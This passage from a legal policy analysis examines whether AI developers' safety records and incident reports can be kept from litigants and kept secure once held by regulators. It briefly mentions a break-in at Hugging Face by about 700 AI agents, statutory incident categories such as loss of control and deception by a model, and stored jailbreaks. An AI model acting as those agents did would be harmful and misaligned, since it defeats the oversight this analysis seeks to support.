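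Few courts have extended the idea to ordinary companies. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews. It said that companies already have good reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits, and that they rarely expect such reviews to stay confidential. A California appeals court went further in 1996, ruling that the state's judges can't create such a privilege because only the legislature can add new ones.

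The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to create privileges. It refused one for academic peer review in 1990, though it recognised one for psychotherapy in 1996. Murphy explains that the court relied partly on the likelihood that patients wouldn't speak without a privilege, so much of the evidence would never exist. A developer could make the same argument about the engineer's memo, but all fifty states already protected psychotherapy in some form, and safety memos have no comparable support. The argument is also weaker for memos because engineers have to describe a fault to somebody to fix it.

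### Asking the regulator instead

The neighbour could also subpoena the regulator for its file or for an inspector's testimony, but federal agencies have considerable power to refuse. In *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a judge could not punish an FBI agent for obeying the Attorney General's order to withhold records. Agencies have since written "Touhy rules", which generally require a litigant to explain what she wants and why, and forbid staff to testify without permission.

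The regulator could easily justify refusing the neighbour's subpoena, since she can get most of the documents from the developer. She could challenge a refusal in federal court, though judges disagree about how much deference the agency deserves. If her lawsuit is in a state court, that court can't enforce the subpoena against a federal agency, so she would need to bring a second case in federal court. Many AI plaintiffs would face this obstacle because they have sued in state courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes one group of lawsuits before the San Francisco Superior Court.

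The government can also withhold drafts and internal debate that preceded a decision, so that officials can argue freely. This protection doesn't normally cover the final finding or purely factual material. A private assessor, such as an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, has no Touhy rules and would have to answer a subpoena like any other private party, unless a statute protected it.

Anyone can request US federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without filing a lawsuit, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government.

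Its modern meaning comes largely from a dispute over nuclear safety reports. The nuclear industry's own safety institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on events at power plants, on condition that the commission not publish them. A campaign group, Critical Mass, requested the reports. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not customarily publish. For information that companies had to provide, the court kept an older and stricter test, under which the usual question was whether release would cause substantial competitive harm.

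The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount of food stamps redeemed at each store. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether the promise is necessary. An AI regulator that wants candid reports should therefore make the promise in writing, including for compulsory reports.

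The promise wouldn't cover everything. The information has to be commercial, and a developer might struggle to show that this is true of every detail of a near miss. Since 2016 an agency can generally withhold information only if it foresees some harm from releasing it. It must also release any parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Exemption 4 covers company secrets repeated in the regulator's conclusions, but not the conclusions themselves. A FOIA exemption is not a privilege, so the neighbour could still obtain the same report from the developer through discovery.

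### How far a judge can protect the files

Judges can limit the damage from discovery with a protective order, which restricts who reads a document and what they may do with it. In the copyright case, the 20 million logs are for "attorneys' eyes only" (Tobitt, 2025, *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*). The neighbour's lawyers might accept similar limits on the recipe, but they would still read the engineer's memo and would probably need to show the logs to their own toxicologist.

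Evidence from one lawsuit can also reach another. In May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs three executives' testimony from Elon Musk's separate case against the company (Weld 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*). A developer that gives a safety record to one victim should expect later victims to ask for it too.

A document is harder to keep secret once someone files it in court, because the public generally has a right to read court records. OpenAI faced this problem in lawsuits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content but had not told the police. The victims, their families and the provincial government sued, and OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs secret.

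On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused to keep the plaintiffs' complaints secret. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected OpenAI's arguments based on a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. She ordered the complaints to become public on 8 December, with redactions for one name and for practical instructions on making explosives or other weapons. If other judges follow her, they would redact the recipe in the neighbour's case but let the public see that the filter failed and what the company knew about it.

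Plaintiffs have also used developers' own published safety documents. In a lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy, her parents cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI set a firmer rule for copyright than for medical advice, and so knew how to build the safeguard she needed. The claims are unproven.

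None of these rulings concerned tests for dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's uplift trials. A judge might restrict access to their results more tightly, but the ordinary relevance standard would still apply.

### England and the European Union

The neighbour would get less evidence before trial in an English court. A party usually has to disclose documents that help or harm either side's case, which would include the engineer's memo, but lawyers can rarely question witnesses under oath before trial. The neighbour could use the documents only for her own case until someone read them out or referred to them in open court.

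English law also gives more protection to companies that cooperate with officials. In a 1988 case, the Court of Appeal let British Coal keep its privilege in documents it had given to the police for a criminal investigation. A developer could probably show its lawyer's analysis to a British regulator in confidence and still withhold it from the neighbour, provided it made clear that it was sharing the analysis only for a limited purpose.

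In the European Union, what a company must disclose in a lawsuit depends mainly on national law, and most member states have nothing like American discovery. A German claimant, for instance, generally has to identify the document she wants. A new product liability directive narrows this difference for software and AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

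### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage candour?

A developer that fears lawsuits might test less as well as write less down. If an engineer never tries fictional prompts, for example, there will be no memo about them. But testing less gives the company little protection, because it can be negligent for failing to look for a danger that it should have found. Knowing about the danger mainly adds to its legal exposure by supporting a claim that it ignored a known risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

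Judges have mostly doubted that the risk of lawsuits would stop companies from disclosing. Murphy pointed out that Qwest handed over its documents even though nearly every appeals court that had considered selective waiver had rejected it. That is good evidence that companies under criminal investigation will cooperate, since they have so much to gain from lenient treatment. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer would volunteer a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed. Qwest also withheld more privileged pages than it disclosed, so the risk of lawsuits may have limited what it handed over.

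Evidence from medicine offers some reassurance that admitting errors need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began a programme of admitting errors to patients and offering compensation, and the rate of new claims later fell by about a third. But claims may have been falling for other reasons, and the compensation may have mattered as well as the honesty. An AI developer that only reported a fault to a regulator might not get the same benefit.

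The Hugging Face break-in is a more direct example. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it. In late September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The nonprofit alleges that about 700 agents took part in the break-in, the same number METR had reported. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

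OpenAI still admitted four more assessors in November, so the lawsuit didn't end its cooperation. But public pressure after the break-in may have outweighed the legal risk, and OpenAI kept control over which employees Apollo could meet. The effect on candour is hard to measure, because a company that decides not to run a test leaves no record of the decision. It is probably greatest for voluntary reports of events that caused no harm, where a company gains little by reporting and could later regret putting the details in writing.

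## Laws that keep disclosures out of civil litigation

Courts rarely protect safety records on their own, but Congress has passed several statutes that keep them out of civil lawsuits, mainly because it feared that companies would otherwise tell officials less. None deals specifically with AI developers. Applying these statutes to the near miss in June shows what the poisoned neighbour could still obtain if Congress copied one of them for AI.

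### Six rules for the five documents

Auditors' disclosures to the PCAOB have some of the broadest protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, documents that the Board prepares or receives in an inspection or investigation, or that others prepare specifically for it, are privileged in every federal and state court and exempt from FOIA. The Board can share them with the SEC and certain other authorities without losing this protection. Plaintiffs still routinely get an auditor's ordinary working papers from the auditor's own files. But copying the statute's word "received" into an AI law would be risky, because a developer could argue that sending an engineer's memo to the regulator made every copy privileged.

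Banks have two protections. One, in place since 2006, lets a bank give privileged material to a supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. Most courts refuse to let other companies do this, which is called selective waiver. Extending the rule to AI developers would protect a lawyer's analysis but not an engineer's memo that was never privileged.

Judges created the other protection, the bank examination privilege, which belongs to the regulator. It covers supervisors' opinions and a bank's replies to them, but not facts. A judge can override it if a litigant's need is strong enough. In 1995, when Procter & Gamble was suing Bankers Trust over derivatives, the Sixth Circuit held that the Federal Reserve's confidentiality rules could not by themselves keep documents out of discovery. The trial judge had to read the documents and decide what the privilege covered.

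The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Litigants can't obtain the report or use it as evidence, and the same applies to any record the operator created solely to prepare it. Other records stay discoverable, and sending privileged material with the report does not waive the privilege. The act also generally stops regulators from using a report to take enforcement action against the operator that filed it.

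The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects analyses and reports that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed private body that studies medical errors. The Act does not cover patients' medical records or anything else that exists separately from the reporting system.

The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes, but federal law forbids using them in a damages suit over the accident. The Board applies this ban to the report containing its conclusions about the cause, so litigants may still use the factual reports written by its investigators.

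The table shows what the neighbour could get under each rule.

| Model | System logs | Engineer's memo | Lawyer's analysis | Report to the regulator | Regulator's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB privilege, 15 U.S.C. 7215(b)(5) | Available from the company | Probably available from the company | Regulator's copy protected, company's copy less certain | Protected | Protected unless released |
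| Bank non-waiver rule, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Available | Available | Protected | Available | No added protection |
| Bank examination privilege, made by judges | Available | Available | No added protection | Replies to officials' opinions protected, facts available | Opinions protected unless a judge overrides the privilege |
| CIRCIA, 6 U.S.C. 681e | Available | Available | Protected | Protected | No added protection |
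| Patient safety act, 42 U.S.C. 299b-22 | Available | Depends on why she wrote it | No clear protection | Doubtful if the law requires the report | No added protection |
| Accident-board rule, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) | Available | Available | No added protection | Available | Public, but she can't use it in her lawsuit |

The neighbour can get the logs under every rule, and could probably get the memo under most of them. The rules differ mainly in how they treat documents that were created because of the regulator.

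### Protecting the report or the facts

Drafters of these laws have to decide whether to protect only what a developer writes for the regulator or the underlying facts as well. Protecting the facts would let a developer withhold logs and memos from a plaintiff by attaching them to its report. If the law protected only the report, the plaintiff could obtain those records but not the developer's explanation of them.

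The Supreme Court dealt with this choice in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a collision at a Washington State intersection in July 1996. The county had applied for federal money to make the intersection safer, and her husband wanted the county's records of earlier accidents there. A federal statute protects data "compiled or collected" for such applications, because Congress worried that local governments would stop identifying dangerous roads if their own lists became evidence against them. The county argued that the statute also protected police accident reports that its public works department had gathered.

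The court unanimously chose a narrower reading. The public works department could withhold the reports it had collected for the application, but the sheriff's office had to produce its own copies, because it had written them for ordinary police work. The court saw no sign that Congress wanted the funding programme to leave accident victims worse off. It also held that Congress could impose the rule on state courts through its power over interstate commerce. A federal law could therefore protect an AI developer's report in the San Francisco Superior Court, where many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT are.

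By the same reasoning, the neighbour could get the logs and the memo from the engineers' files but not from the folder the company put together for the regulator. A document with two purposes is harder to classify. Suppose the developer analyses the faulty filter in July, partly to plan the repair and partly to brief officials. CIRCIA would not protect this analysis, because the developer did not create it solely for the report. A cautious company might then keep its internal analysis vague and save the clear explanation for the regulator, which could make the repair worse. But if the law protected everything written partly for the regulator, lawyers would soon make sure that almost every safety document in the company qualified.

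Hospitals have litigated this problem because they often write an incident report both for a patient safety organisation and to comply with state law. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal act did not protect a report that the state required the hospital to create. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse medical incidents, and its Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2017. An Illinois appeals court, by contrast, protected reports in 2018 after a hospital showed that it had prepared them only for its patient safety organisation.

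The new AI laws make incident reports compulsory, so if Congress copied the patient safety act, a court might decide that the reports most useful to the regulator were unprotected. CIRCIA avoids this problem by expressly covering compulsory reports.

The patient safety act can also keep records from officials. Illinois regulators subpoenaed reports of medication errors by three Walgreens pharmacists. Walgreens had sent the reports to its patient safety organisation, and in 2012 an appeals court ruled that the state could not have them. An AI law that encouraged developers to confide in private assessors would need to guarantee the regulator access to the same material.

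The European Union has more precise rules for cartels. A company that confesses to price-fixing can escape a fine under a leniency programme, but its customers may then sue it for damages. Under a 2014 directive, national courts may never order anyone to disclose the confession. They may order disclosure of other material the company prepared specifically for the investigation, such as its replies to questions, but only after the competition authority has closed the case. They may order disclosure of ordinary business records at any time. A claimant who suspects a company has labelled an ordinary record as a confession can ask the judge to check.

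The directive also limits how much the first company to confess must pay of the damages owed by other cartel members. This goes further than secrecy because it reduces the company's liability. Even so, leniency applications in Europe fell in the years after 2014, and many competition lawyers blame the growth of damages claims, which the same directive made easier to bring. Customers still learned of the cartel and sued, which was the main drawback of confessing, even though the confession was protected.

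### Do people report more when the law protects them?

The best-known evidence comes from Danish air traffic control. Controllers had risked punishment and press coverage if they reported mistakes, and they reported very few. In 2001 Denmark made their reports confidential and largely protected them from sanctions. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says that the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Much of the increase probably came from minor events that nobody had reported before. Reported cases of aircraft flying too close together, a more consistent measure, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

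This compares one service before and after a reform, with no control group, but the change was so large and sudden that the law probably caused much of it. It is less clear which part of the law did so, because Denmark changed the rules on punishment and confidentiality together. Danish controllers also had little reason to fear American-style discovery.

American pilots report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA ran the first version in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has received roughly 100,000 reports a year. Its main defence against lawsuits is that NASA removes the names from the reports, so the records no longer identify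 anyone.

Airlines' own voluntary reporting programmes are a closer test of whether a discovery bar is necessary. After a 2006 Comair crash killed 49 people in Lexington, Kentucky, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for reports employees had made under one of these programmes. Airlines kept the programmes going. In 2012 Congress protected such reports from FOIA requests but did not add a general bar on discovery. Voluntary reporting can evidently survive without that bar, though nobody knows how many reports airlines would have received if Congress had added it.

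Medicine gives less reason to think that litigation is the main obstacle to disclosure. In a 2012 report, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with events that reviewers had found in the medical records of Medicare patients. Hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, although nearly every state already gave hospitals' internal reviews some legal protection. Staff had not recognised most of the other events as something they should report. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses at six South Australian hospitals and reported in 2006 that the most common deterrent to reporting was a lack of feedback, which about 60% mentioned.

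Hospital managers worry more about lawsuits. In a study published in 2005, Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed 203 hospital leaders in six states. 69% thought a compulsory reporting system without confidentiality would discourage reporting within their own hospitals, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These were predictions by people who would benefit from confidentiality. Still, managers and their lawyers decide what a company tells officials, so their fears may affect an AI developer's reports even if its engineers are happy to talk.

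The sharing of cyber threat information by companies is probably the nearest comparison. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing this information and exempts what they share from FOIA. The homeland security department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators passing through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A large contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of liability protection. But it suggests that legal protection won't sustain a reporting system if its users see other problems. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would renew the 2015 law.

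There is fairly good evidence that protecting individuals from punishment increases reporting, but only thin evidence for a bar on civil discovery. For AI, the nearest equivalent to protecting pilots is protecting the engineer from being fired for reporting the filter's failures. The June draft included a ban on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California law and the Illinois bill go further and require an internal process for anonymous reports. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no whistleblower section.

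### What the AI laws protect

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on frontier developers, exempts some records from FOIA but doesn't protect any from discovery. The exemption covers reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under the section on IVOs, the licensed private assessors. It doesn't cover incident reports, because they come under a different section. It also doesn't cover the regular summaries of risks from internal use or the unredacted versions of documents that developers publish.

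The bill gives incident reports weaker protection. The Under Secretary must set up a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. This would help the government withhold the reports under FOIA's Exemption 4, but only where the information is commercial. The Attorney General can also request the IVOs' own materials, but the bill's FOIA exemption mentions only material disclosed to the Under Secretary, so copies at the Justice Department would depend on FOIA's ordinary exemptions. State attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports as well, and a federal FOIA exemption would not bind them.

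The bill does not stop the neighbour from demanding an incident report or an IVO's assessment from the developer, and it does not preserve privilege in a legal analysis that the developer shows to an IVO. Its section on state law leaves generally applicable laws in place, including negligence and product liability law.

The bill would give plaintiffs more documents to request. Developers and IVOs would have to keep each unredacted assessment, with its supporting materials, for at least five years. A developer would have to keep its annual audit reports for as long as it has a frontier model in use, and for five years after that. The public versions would describe what the developer had redacted and why, so plaintiffs' lawyers would know what to request. These rules would help a regulator check old claims, but without any limit on discovery, they also give a developer's lawyers a reason to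 keep the assessor's questions narrow.

Officials who receive incident reports could also use them against the developer. A large developer would break the law by failing to follow its own safety framework. If its incident report admitted that staff had ignored the framework, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each day of the violation, and so could a state attorney general who had opted in. CIRCIA generally rules out using reports this way. An AI regulator probably shouldn't copy that rule in full, because it needs to act on what it learns, but it could promise lower penalties to companies that report promptly.

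The short deadline creates another risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report once they had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, so an honest first report will often be wrong about the cause. They could amend the report afterwards, but if a developer blamed a software update on Monday and the filter's design on Friday, a plaintiff could tell a jury that the developer had changed its story. This risk is one of the better arguments for protecting the report while leaving the logs discoverable.

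The July bill probably wouldn't require the developer to report either event in the example. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot user getting half a recipe falls outside this definition, and so does a single poisoning. The June draft also counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which would have covered the near miss. The developer could still disclose the weakness voluntarily in a confidential report on catastrophic risk, though fear of lawsuits might deter it.

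Lori Trahan's revision may change this. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it expands incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) adds that, according to her summary of 19 November, state laws would survive if they are more protective than the federal one. The July bill would have displaced them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version named the California, New York and Illinois measures as targets. If state laws survive, developers may have to report the same incident to several governments with different confidentiality rules. The federal law would then need an explicit provision that any protection for reports applies in state courts. Otherwise a state could argue that making the reports public is more protective of its residents.

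The SAFE AI Act, a separate bipartisan proposal, would raise the same problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory incident reports and civil penalties, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. It does not mention protecting the reports in lawsuits.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and employees' reports from the state's public records law but, like the FRONTIER Act, does not bar discovery. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar scheme with a shorter deadline, and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison lists no protection for their reports in lawsuits. State legislatures could add that protection. California's evidence code already keeps the records of hospital peer-review committees out of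 discovery, and the state could use that rule as a model for AI. But a federal court hearing a federal claim would not have to follow a state privilege.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties apply to the officials, so a claimant can still seek the same documents from the developer, and the new product liability directive will make that easier in many member states. The EU gives companies that confess to price-fixing a specific protection in court, but it has not extended that protection to companies that report dangerous AI incidents.

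### Immunity for the assessors

The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from lawsuits much more firmly than it protects the information they handle. A licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes that term from the law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, which defines it as intentionally pursuing a wrongful purpose, knowingly and without justification, despite an obvious risk that the harm would very probably outweigh any benefit.

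A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, and only in a federal court. She could not begin discovery until the IVO had been able to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled. The IVO would also win automatically if it had acted consistently with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance. Since evidence of intent would mostly be in the IVO's own emails, few victims could describe the misconduct well enough to avoid dismissal.

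Oddly, the IVO is harder to sue when the harm is larger. The neighbour's poisoning affected one person, so the immunity probably wouldn't apply and she could try to sue the IVO for ordinary negligence, though she might struggle to show that it owed her a duty of care. If the same faulty assessment contributed to the deaths of 60 people, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all, because the exception doesn't cover property.

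There is a reasonable case for some immunity. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment, and no insurer is likely to cover it for a catastrophe costing billions. Without protection, competent organisations might refuse the work. But a cap on damages, perhaps a multiple of the IVO's fees, would address most of that concern and still make carelessness expensive. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan surprisingly doesn't mention the immunity, even though the clause removes people's right to sue.

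Immunity from liability also doesn't make the IVO's files secret. The pause in discovery applies only to lawsuits against the IVO under this exception, so it wouldn't protect the assessor's notes in the neighbour's case against the developer.

### What victims would lose

Any law that protects safety reports will sometimes keep evidence from plaintiffs with good claims. Plaintiffs in AI cases depend heavily on the developer's records. A driver can have an engineer examine the wrecked car, and a patient can ask for her medical file, but the neighbour has neither the logs nor the filter, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time she sues. If she can't show that the developer knew about fictional prompts in April, she may lose her claim for punitive damages, and the developer will have less reason to act on the next warning.

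Lawsuits can also reveal defects that regulators miss. In 2007 federal car safety officials considered investigating airbag failures in the Chevrolet Cobalt and decided against it. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed the ignition switch without changing its part number. General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. If giving engineering records to the regulator had made them privileged everywhere, the Meltons' lawyer might never have proved what was wrong with the switch.

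This is a strong reason to keep the facts discoverable, as CIRCIA does. The neighbour would then have the logs and the memo, and could question the engineer under oath. She could not obtain the company's report or its lawyer's analysis, but without protection the company might have written a blander report and shown the analysis to nobody. This works only if the developer keeps ordinary records. A company could tell its engineers to write nothing about a failure until they were drafting the protected report. The law should therefore require developers to log safeguard failures as they happen and keep the logs for several years, whether or not they report the failures.

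Protection should also end if the company lied. The FRONTIER Act bans knowingly false statements in the transparency reports that developers publish, but not in confidential incident reports, although lying to federal officials is generally a crime anyway. The neighbour can't show that a report is false without reading it, but a judge could read it privately and compare it with the logs. Courts already do something similar with cockpit recordings. A judge can release an unpublished part of a recording to the parties, under a protective order, after listening to it and concluding that a fair trial requires it.

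Too much judicial discretion would undermine the protection, because a developer deciding what to write within 72 hours needs to know whether the report will stay private. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a case about attorney-client privilege, the Supreme Court said an uncertain privilege is little better than none. The exception should be narrow, applying, for example, when the report is evidence of fraud or contains an essential fact the victim can't get elsewhere.

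Protecting disclosures for a limited time does little to encourage candour, because a company that fears liability will fear it just as much two years later. It can protect an investigation well, as the EU's rule for cartel cases does by withholding some material until the authority closes its case. Delay can also hurt victims. Californians generally have two years to sue over a personal injury, so the neighbour might run out of time before the report became available. If Congress wanted temporary protection, it would have to pause that deadline.

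Congress could instead reduce how much victims need to prove. If developers were strictly liable for certain harms, the neighbour would have to show that the chatbot supplied the recipe, which she could do from the logs, but she would not have to show what anyone at the company knew. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules alongside compulsory incident reports. Strict liability would make the company's report less important to her case. But each reported failure could also cost the developer more, giving it even more reason to want its reports protected.

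## Securing the files and deciding what the public learns

A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's report even if the law keeps it out of court. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. The regulator might store working jailbreaks for five companies' models in one place, along with descriptions of how each company protects its weights. Without the regulator, a thief would have to break into all five companies to get those jailbreaks.

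Such a theft could also do more harm than one at a bank regulator, where a stolen loan file mostly hurts the bank and its customers. A stolen prompt that defeats a biological filter is useful to anyone who buys it. If the regulator kept its own copy of a model without safeguards, a thief who stole that copy wouldn't need the prompt.

### The breach at the bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, learned in February 2025 that an intruder had been reading its email. The intruder used a service account, a type of account that software uses for routine jobs, with administrator power to open other people's mailboxes. SecurityWeek's *Treasury's OCC Says Hackers Had Access to 150,000 Emails* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that the intruder had access to roughly 150,000 emails in 103 accounts, starting in May 2023. If so, about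 21 months passed before Microsoft noticed the activity and alerted the agency.

In April the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had obtained supervisory information from banks as well as the agency's own non-public material. The agency was still reading the emails to find out what they contained. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly give the OCC assessments of weak points in their computer systems. Banks also pass on the contents of national security letters, which can name the targets of terrorism and espionage investigations. It was unclear whether the intruder had found any of this material.

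The OCC was slow to explain how serious the breach was. On 26 February it announced that it had found "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no indication of an impact on the financial sector. On 8 April it notified Congress of a major incident. Some banks learned the extent of the breach from Bloomberg. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025), four financial trade associations pointed out that the OCC gives banks only 36 hours to report a serious computer incident.

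JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, and Banking Dive cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America did too. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision because of an earlier OCC order, kept sharing. OCC examiners working inside the banks also kept their access. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. The banks had good reason to worry, but the episode suggests that a regulator that fails to protect secrets may lose some of its access. A law creating an AI regulator should state which kinds of access continue after a breach, most obviously review on the company's premises.

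The trade associations asked regulators to delete the sensitive files they already had and to stop requiring banks to send more by email or through online portals. Officials would instead read the files at the bank, or on a bank computer that limited copying and printing. The associations also wanted fewer examinations, so security was not their only aim. Still, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accepted much of the request in their July 2026 *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*.

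Under this approach, a bank identifies information it considers highly sensitive, such as the detailed results of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into its systems. Examiners decide whether the information qualifies, and whether to read it on site, on the bank's own systems or in a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need it for the official record and their superiors approve.

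The agencies also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours, but the 72 hours start only after the agency determines which banks the breach affected. Two months after discovering its own breach, the OCC was still working that out. An AI regulator would have so few companies to notify that it could warn them all as soon as it confirmed a breach.

### Holding less information

Almost everything a regulator wants from a frontier developer would count as highly sensitive, so the regulator has to plan to keep very little on its own systems and still be able to prove what it found.

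| Method | How mature it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review on company premises or systems | Routine in banking | The company can see which files officials open |
| Limits on notes and copying | Routine | Officials may struggle to prove what they read |
| Need-to-know access | Routine, but often badly enforced | An administrator's account may bypass it |
| Isolated testing facility | Routine for state secrets, less so for large AI models | Expensive and slow to set up |
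| Deletion schedule | Technically easy | Destroys evidence that a later inquiry may need |
| Cryptographic fingerprint of a file | Mature and cheap | Can't recover a file that the company has lost |
| Secure enclave | On sale, but AI evaluators have mostly used it in trials | Vulnerable to someone with physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mostly research for large models | Slow, and can't show that a test was any good |

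Banks have the most experience with regulators reviewing data on the company's own systems. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends bank-hosted applications, screen-sharing or on-site visits for the most sensitive data. An AI developer might learn a lot, though, from seeing which files an inspector opened. If she opened every file on fictional prompts, the company could guess what she was about to test. She could hide her interest by requesting far more files than she needed.

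The company could also change a file after she had read it. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a simple way to detect this. The regulator runs the file through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, and keeps only the string. If the company later produces an altered file, its string won't match the one the regulator kept. The method only works if the company keeps the file, so it has to be paired with a legal duty to retain records.

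Need-to-know access limits each official to the files her work requires. An inspector assigned to OpenAI couldn't open files on jailbreaks of Anthropic's models, and neither could a thief who stole her password. The OCC's intruder got around this kind of barrier by using an account with access to many mailboxes, so the regulator should store its most dangerous files where its email administrators can't open them.

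Deleting old files reduces what an intruder finds on the first day, but it does little against one who stays for 21 months and reads each message as it arrives. American agencies also can't delete records whenever they like, because the Federal Records Act generally requires them to follow schedules the National Archives has approved.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, each state attorney general who opted in to receive incident reports would also get developers' summaries of risks from internal use. This could spread copies widely, and each attorney general's computer system would be another target for thieves. The bill allows but doesn't require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules for sending these files securely.

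Officials can run the most dangerous tests in a facility with no connection to the internet. Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Claude models in a top-secret environment for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Isolation protects the test questions as well as the answers. Testing every release this way is harder, because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware and the developer has to trust the facility with its weights.

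A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, could reduce the need for that trust. It hides data from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of which program ran. The developer loads its model, the regulator loads its secret virology questions, and each sees only the score. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in.

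Enclaves are less secure against someone who can touch the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a computer's memory to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The researchers could also fake the signed statements for Nvidia's AI chips. A developer that hosted the test in its own data centre would have this physical access, so the regulator should put the machine somewhere neither side controls alone.

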